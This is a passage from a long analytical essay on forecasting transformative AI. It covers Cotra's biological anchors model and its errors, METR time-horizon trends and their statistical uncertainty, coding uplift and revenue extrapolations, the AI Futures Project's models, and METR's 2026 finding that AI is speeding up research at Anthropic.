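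A forecaster who thinks the two growth rates are equally likely should average the two probability curves. The median is then about 2033, and the middle 68% runs from about 2029 to 2039. Cotra's model left out this uncertainty. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, criticized it for using single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, which made the forecast too confident.

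### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI, rejected Cotra's method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses cannot be used to infer how much a machine with a completely different design will need. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, adds that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He thought researchers would probably discover a better approach before the 2050s, and that nobody could model such a discovery as a steady improvement in algorithms.

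This is a good objection to treating any of the anchors as a measurement. Evolution did not optimize brains to save computation, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food. Carlsmith had made a similar point about his own estimates, noting that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

Cotra defended the method by arguing that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. If that route becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

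I find that defence partly convincing. It addresses the concern that a better method might exist, but only if brute force would eventually work. A project might be able to afford 10³⁵ operations and still lack the data or feedback to use them well. The defence also makes 2052 an odd median, because if faster routes are possible, the median for transformative AI by any route should be earlier, unless obstacles that the model leaves out, such as regulation, would cause an offsetting delay.

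### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that Cotra's framework was sound but that one bad input made its predicted date wrong. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model that Davidson built on the same framework. Davidson added AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median date about ten years earlier, to 2043.

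Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close, but they had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was three times. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant scale for predicting dates. The rest comes from faster growth in actual computation, partly because companies made each training run longer. The two overall growth rates are close to those in the invented example, where the slower one delayed the median by five years.

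Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra reduced this to about 1.3-fold a year because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear test than on general intelligence.

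The adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even the original figure would have closed only about a third of the gap. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. They had much more room to improve on the hardest tasks.

Cotra had admitted that she spent the least time on this part of her model. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things, because a few inputs determined the answer.

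When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, the resulting forecast for AGI was 2030. This is encouraging for the method, but it shows only that the corrected model agrees with other recent forecasts. Nobody can check the date or the amount of computation AGI requires until AGI arrives.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from February 2026, argues that estimating the required computation was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It points out that Kokotajlo kept her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. It is hard to tell from the evidence so far which side is right, because a high estimate of the requirement and a low estimate of growth both make the forecast later. The new growth rates are enough to explain most of the change in dates even if the requirement was right, but it could still be wrong by several orders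 of magnitude.

Measurements of what AI can do give some indirect evidence about the horizon lengths. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and in early 2026 were close to handling day-long tasks. Since this had not produced AGI, the shortest horizons look too short. The longest look unnecessary because people can usually divide a project into shorter parts. But METR's time horizon concerns the tasks a system can do after training, while effective horizon length concerns the feedback it needs during training. A system might learn to do week-long tasks from much quicker feedback.

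### Current estimates of the inputs

The price trend has been the most reliable part of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed, and that algorithms improve about threefold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress in algorithms, at about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training computation, *F*, as follows:

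*C = k log F + b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, the researchers looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training method for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

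The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The first LLaMA generation alone gives a fivefold improvement and the second gives fourfold, but the third gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale, which may not be true.

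That range is very wide for a forecast of dates. If actual computation grows 3.6-fold a year, covering the five orders of magnitude in the invented example would take nine years with no progress in algorithms, less than four years with sixfold progress a year, and just over two years with fiftyfold progress a year.

Errors in estimates of training computation would also change the result. If researchers overestimate the computation used to train recent models in particular, they will underestimate progress in algorithms, because those models achieved their results with less computation than estimated. In the formula Ho and colleagues used, overestimating *F* by a factor of three makes *b* too low by about 0.18, or more than half a year's progress.

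As a rough calculation, suppose a leading model in 2026 used 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, training an equally capable model with 2020 methods would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have taken about 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures fall between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors. With actual computation growing 3.6-fold a year, projects would reach the middle of the medium-horizon anchor in about 2032 at the slower rate of algorithmic improvement and in late 2029 at the faster one. These dates are two decades earlier than Cotra's median, although they assume the same computing requirement.

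### What is left of the method

Cotra was right to expect that developers would keep improving AI by training larger models, and that forecasters could measure much of the improvement as effective compute. Her model also helps people who predict different dates find where they disagree, because they can compare their assumptions about compute requirements, growth rates and spending.

The brain comparisons have held up less well. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, and the final answer depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgement. In 2023, Epoch AI tried to avoid comparisons with the brain with its "direct approach", which uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a language model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's over a whole task. It assumes instead that a model that can imitate the written record of a task can also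 do the task.

Forecasters can also learn about the requirement by waiting. In the invented example with tenfold growth, if 2031 arrived without human-level AI, forecasters could rule out every requirement below 10³¹, and the median date would move to 2033. Waiting is slow, so to find out whether human-level AI is close, forecasters also need to measure what the systems trained so far can do.

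## How far can measured trends in AI ability be extended?

Ordinary test scores are a poor basis for a long forecast because they stop at 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses a scale with more room, rating tasks by how long skilled people need to do them. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Kwa and West's organisation, METR, has since updated the measurements, and many forecasters extrapolate them.

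### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. An AI system gets six attempts at each task, and a program scores each attempt.

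METR fits a curve to each system's results. If *t* is the length of a task and *p* the system's chance of completing it, the curve is

*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t*.

A more capable system has a higher *α*. The slope *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(−*β*). At the 50% horizon the odds are even and the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is log 4, about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon.

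The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the two horizons are not separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that a system's 80% horizon can get shorter if the system improves only on very long tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

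### The trend up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the trend line began:

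| Systems released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both figures in the first row use the original measurements for the oldest systems, which METR did not retest. In the other rows, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, mostly because METR changed the tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

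The newest systems soon became too capable for even the larger task set to measure reliably. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

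METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to 40 takes just under five months (1.3 doublings), so the new figure fits the earlier ones reasonably well.

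### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. A system's result on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, so systems that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, though Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone. In August 2026, the leading score was rising by about 15 points a year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that the index can cover more tests than the time horizon because its units have no meaning outside the index. This lack of outside meaning also makes the index harder to use for forecasting dates, since nobody knows which score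 would correspond to human-level work.

### From a horizon to a date

To turn the time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time. If the horizon is *H* now and has to reach *K*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

*d × log₂(K/H)*.

If the leading 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, about a fifth of the 50% horizon that METR gave for Mythos Preview, then a working month of about 167 hours was 5.75 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours was 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working year after about 37 months, in June 2029. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 65 months, until October 2031.

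The next table adds a much harder target and two trends whose doubling time changes. In one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the other, 10% more. The first doubling takes four months in both.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | Steady, 4 months | Each 10% longer | Steady, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 5.75 | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months | 40 months |
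| Working year | 9.3 | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months | 65 months |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | 33 months | 64 months | 143 months | 112 months |

The dates run from late 2027 to 2038, although every column starts from the same measurement.

### How much random error adds

Real trends are bumpy, and statisticians can calculate how much error the bumps should cause. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied the falling costs of dozens of technologies. They treated the logarithm of the cost as moving by a fixed amount each period, plus a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. If a forecaster estimates the fixed amount from *m* past periods and extends the trend by *τ* periods, the variance of the error is

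*σ²(τ + τ²/m)*.

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up one by one. The second comes from past shocks, which made the estimated growth rate slightly wrong, and this error repeats in every future period. The second term is larger whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the data used to make it.

For the time horizon, we can use periods of four months and suppose that *σ* is 0.3 doublings, so that a typical period multiplies the horizon by between 1.6 and 2.5. The record from the start of 2024 to May 2026 covers *m* = 7 periods, and a horizon of one working year is *τ* = 9.3 periods away. The variance is then 0.09 × (9.3 + 12.4), or about 2.0, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings, equivalent to between five and six months.

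That is small compared with the differences in the table. With a steady four-month doubling time, raising the target from one working month to 100 working years makes the date 41 months later. For the working-year target, switching between the two bent trends changes the date by 32 months. Farmer and Lafond also give a version for shocks that tend to persist, which makes the error larger, but both versions assume that the underlying growth rate stays constant.

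A longer record can make the calculation misleading. If the forecaster goes back to 2019, *m* rises to 22 and the standard deviation falls to just over four months. But growth was much slower before 2024, which is a reason to doubt that there is one fixed rate.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one or two extra successes on the longest tasks can noticeably raise a system's horizon, and that AI companies deliberately train their systems on this kind of work.

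This uncertainty is a serious problem for measuring a system's exact horizon, but it matters less for forecasting dates. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Mistakes in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift a forecast by only five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

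An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the doubling time. METR would have introduced such an error if it had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

Tasks may also not get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 hours there could be another easy stretch or an unusually hard one, and we can't tell which from the existing data.

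### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but most jobs depend on other people, on knowledge that nobody has written down, and on results that a program cannot score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than someone who knows the project could do. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

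Some of the new tasks from November require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

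If AI is behind on messy work but improving at the same rate, the forecast only needs a fixed delay. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, AI's ability on real work would be about 20 months behind.

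Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, a fixed delay is too short. But four months is a short time, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold the measured horizon down. METR's comparison across other subjects found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, which supports a fixed delay. However, Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of paid work where the time a task takes humans barely predicted whether AI would succeed at it, so a time horizon may mean little for some jobs.

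### Which horizon would be enough?

Forecasters do not agree on what horizon corresponds to human-level work, or even to an Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier.

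The required success rate is just as uncertain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. Requiring 99% instead of 80% would add four and a half doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes four months. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

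People fail at long tasks too, so another approach is to find the task length at which AI's success rate drops below theirs. On this measure, the online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* arrives at the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as those METR hired, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. The success curves for people and AI are nearly parallel, so a small error in the human results can greatly change where they cross. The same assumption about well-paid people moved the post's estimated date for human-level performance only from early to late 2026. That date applies only to METR's tasks, so it does not show that AI has matched people at work in general.

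### Is growth faster than exponential?

There is a theoretical reason to expect the trend to bend upwards. An AI system that could match skilled people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since then are evidence of acceleration, but they could also reflect a single change of pace around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January results, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding success on tasks. It predicts that growth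 will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

Other recent evidence points to further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes METR's investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR concluded that Anthropic's systems had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

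### Extending coding uplift and revenue

Because the target horizon is so unclear, the AI Futures Project looked for other trends to extend. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* favours coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026 and would be 20x when an Automated Coder arrived. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The choice of target affects the date less here than it does for time horizons. The target in the group's full model, which also simulates AI's effect on research, is 32x, and using it adds only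 three or four months.

The present level is much harder to pin down:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Months to 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | low end of an earlier METR study | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | high end of the same study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic employees' average answer in April | 13 | September 2027 |

METR believed its study's figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably give figures that are too high. They may count work they would never have done without AI as time saved, and they have reasons to think well of their own product.

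The growth rate has the same weakness. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. If 1.25x was accurate but the true final uplift was only 1.7x, the doubling time was nearly five months. Kokotajlo allows for some of this in his five-month figure, but he also relies on the impressions of other researchers he respects.

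For the revenue version, the forecasters note that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend that relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. Companies report revenue in dollars, which makes it easier to measure than uplift, but revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue target moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

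Trends in time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in advance, which counts in his favour. But the same person chose all three targets and the trends are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be.

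## What happens to a forecast if AI speeds up AI research?

Forecasters who extend a past trend in a straight line assume that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. AI companies already use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this help makes the next system arrive sooner, and that system helps even more, their forecast will be too late.

Forecasters who want to account for AI speeding up AI research have to simulate that feedback loop. The dates they predict then depend on how much of the research AI can take over, how long the remaining work has to wait for experiments, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

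### What decides the strength of the loop

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Two hours of work, one of them coding, now takes an hour and an eighth, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other hour remains. To make the whole job ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least 90% of it. Researchers can do somewhat better by switching to projects that need a lot of code and little thought, but the share of work left to humans still affects the overall speed more than how fast AI does the rest.

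Research also needs chips to run the experiments that test ideas. The Cobb–Douglas formula from economics is a common way to model this. If labour and computation matter equally, research output is the square root of their product, so ten times as much labour with the same chips gives only about 3.2 times the output.

The remaining quantity is the return to research effort. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model is

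*growth rate of S = c × E / S^(1/r)*,

where *c* is a constant. As *S* rises, the same effort produces less growth, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. A low *r* means that ideas run out quickly. While humans do the research and their numbers grow steadily, *S* grows *r* times as fast as *E*.

With full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* now rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(1 − 1/*r*). Each doubling of *S* takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before if *r* is 2, the same time if *r* is 1, and about 1.2 times as long if *r* is 0.8.

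The ratio greatly affects how quickly AI improves. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 13 months at a ratio of 0.7, 40 months at a ratio of 1, and almost nine years at a ratio of 1.2. Nobody has observed fully automated research, so modellers have to infer the ratio from research by humans.

Tom Davidson added this feedback loop to Cotra's biological anchors model in 2023. As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute a system would need to do all of them, compared with 20% of them. At each step of the simulation, automation and available computation determined the research effort, which improved the software. Better software and more training computation then automated more tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model gave AGI in about 2040 (Crox's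 review gives a median of 2043). Epoch AI later built a similar model, GATE, whose median settings give 2034.

Both models estimated the computation needed for AGI from comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project wanted to estimate it from what AI systems can already do.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The group published its first attempt, the *Timelines Forecast*, with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is a system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and that the company can run many copies of. It is a somewhat harder milestone than an Automated Coder (AC).

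The simpler of the AI Futures Project's two methods extended METR's time horizon to the length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need, then moved the date earlier to allow for AI's help with research. In some runs the horizon doubled at a steady rate, and in others each doubling took less time than the last. With every other input at its median, the accelerating curve gave January 2027 and the steady one gave September 2028.

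In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who writes about AI forecasts, published a long critique of the model. Its main objection was that the accelerating curve has an early date built in. When each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the time until the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the horizon's starting length.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, a horizon of 15 minutes grows to a working month in about 25 months. A horizon a million times shorter, about a thousandth of a second, takes 38 months. Correcting a millionfold overestimate of AI's present horizon would therefore delay the forecast by only 13 months, compared with more than six years if every doubling took four months. Such a forecast depends mostly on how quickly doubling times are assumed to shrink, and little on what AI can do now.

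titotal also argued that the model's curves fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that there were too few measurements to justify any particular bend. The theoretical argument for some acceleration is reasonable, but it gives no indication of when the curve should start to bend or how sharply.

Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own was 2030. In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put the same milestone in December 2031 when run with Lifland's median inputs. That is almost five years later than the old accelerating curve. The group traces the change to four causes:

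| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | about 1 year later |

The first row includes a conceptual mistake and a programming bug. The conceptual mistake was the old model's assumption that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the formula above, doubling *E* once doubles the growth rate at first. But *S* then rises faster, so ideas get harder to find sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate unless *E* keeps growing faster than before.

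These corrections had much more effect than new evidence about AI, so anyone who in early 2026 adopted a later forecast because the AI 2027 team had done so was mostly reacting to fixes to a model.

The new model was still open to titotal's main objection, because its central assumption was still an accelerating horizon. Users can switch that assumption off. Kokotajlo reported that a steady trend, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave 2030.

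### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts with two inputs from outside the loop, the leading company's computation and its human researchers. The forecasters expect growth in both to slow as the company runs into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment.

The next part predicts when AI will automate coding (AC). It projects the time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time, so a chip shortage delays each doubling and help from AI makes it come sooner. In the original version, AC arrived when the horizon reached a chosen length. Since August 2026, the forecasters have given most weight to coding uplift. Before AC, AI automates part of the coding, which lets the company run more experiments until compute runs short.

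Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, comes next. Lifland assumed in December that a company's best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives once AI can do all the coding and has taste equal to the best human's. If AI already has good taste when it masters coding, the gap between AC and SAR is short.

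The last part covers what happens after SAR, when humans no longer contribute. Faster coding then helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough computation to run all the experiments. Further acceleration depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the one before in the median simulation. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, they shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

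Growth in the chip supply speeds up all these cases. Overall, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 43% chance that it would within three years. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that, in virtually all mental work, is twice as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of a median professional. Lifland raised the figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

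This last part has the weakest foundation, because forecasters can check the model's scale for taste only within the human range. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is worth 3.7 median researchers, then by the same rule a researcher nine standard deviations above is worth 3.7³, or about 51. Nobody has observed such a researcher, and there may be no experiments that much better to choose from.

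### From December 2025 to August 2026

These were the group's main forecasts over the following year, after its members had adjusted the model's output by judgement:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | median late 2029 | not clearly stated |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | median mid-2032 | not clearly stated |
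| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | median mid-2028 | not clearly stated |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | median mid-2030 | not clearly stated |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | median January 2030 | as fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | as fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | all authors | SAR | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
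| November 2026 | all authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The April change came mostly from better measurements. METR had released its new set of tasks, and the latest systems had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

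In August the dates moved only slightly, although the group had changed the model substantially. The group anchored AC to coding uplift. It also added the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made very fast progress after AC less likely.

Three months later, all the authors expected SAR in 2027. Since an AI must be able to do all the coding to count as a SAR, Lifland's median for AC must also have moved earlier by at least two years. Between April and August it had moved by only about half a year.

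### What METR found at Anthropic

The main cause was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

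The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's systems rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated that the rate had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

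Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its past rate. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives a similar figure, 1.72. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November 2026.

The group also checked when a simulation resembling the *AI 2027* scenario would reach 1.7x. It did so in about April 2027, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By this measure, events were about five months ahead of a scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

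A speedup of 1.7x is larger than it may sound, because it describes the overall pace of progress, and human labour is only one driver of that pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the overall pace. Effective compute grows through both better software and more training computation. If the two had been contributing equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple. If software had been contributing twice as much as computation, software progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

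Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of the increase in software progress, so doubling or tripling that progress requires a factor of four to nine. Because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the factor needed by now may be about ten.

This depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour's exponent in the Cobb–Douglas formula were 0.7 instead of 0.5, multiplying labour by only 2.7 to 4.8 would make software progress two to three times as fast. Cotra finds some support for the higher number in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff reported being about 12 times as fast with internal systems. But METR considered those polls very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and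 warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own speed.

### Filtering the simulations

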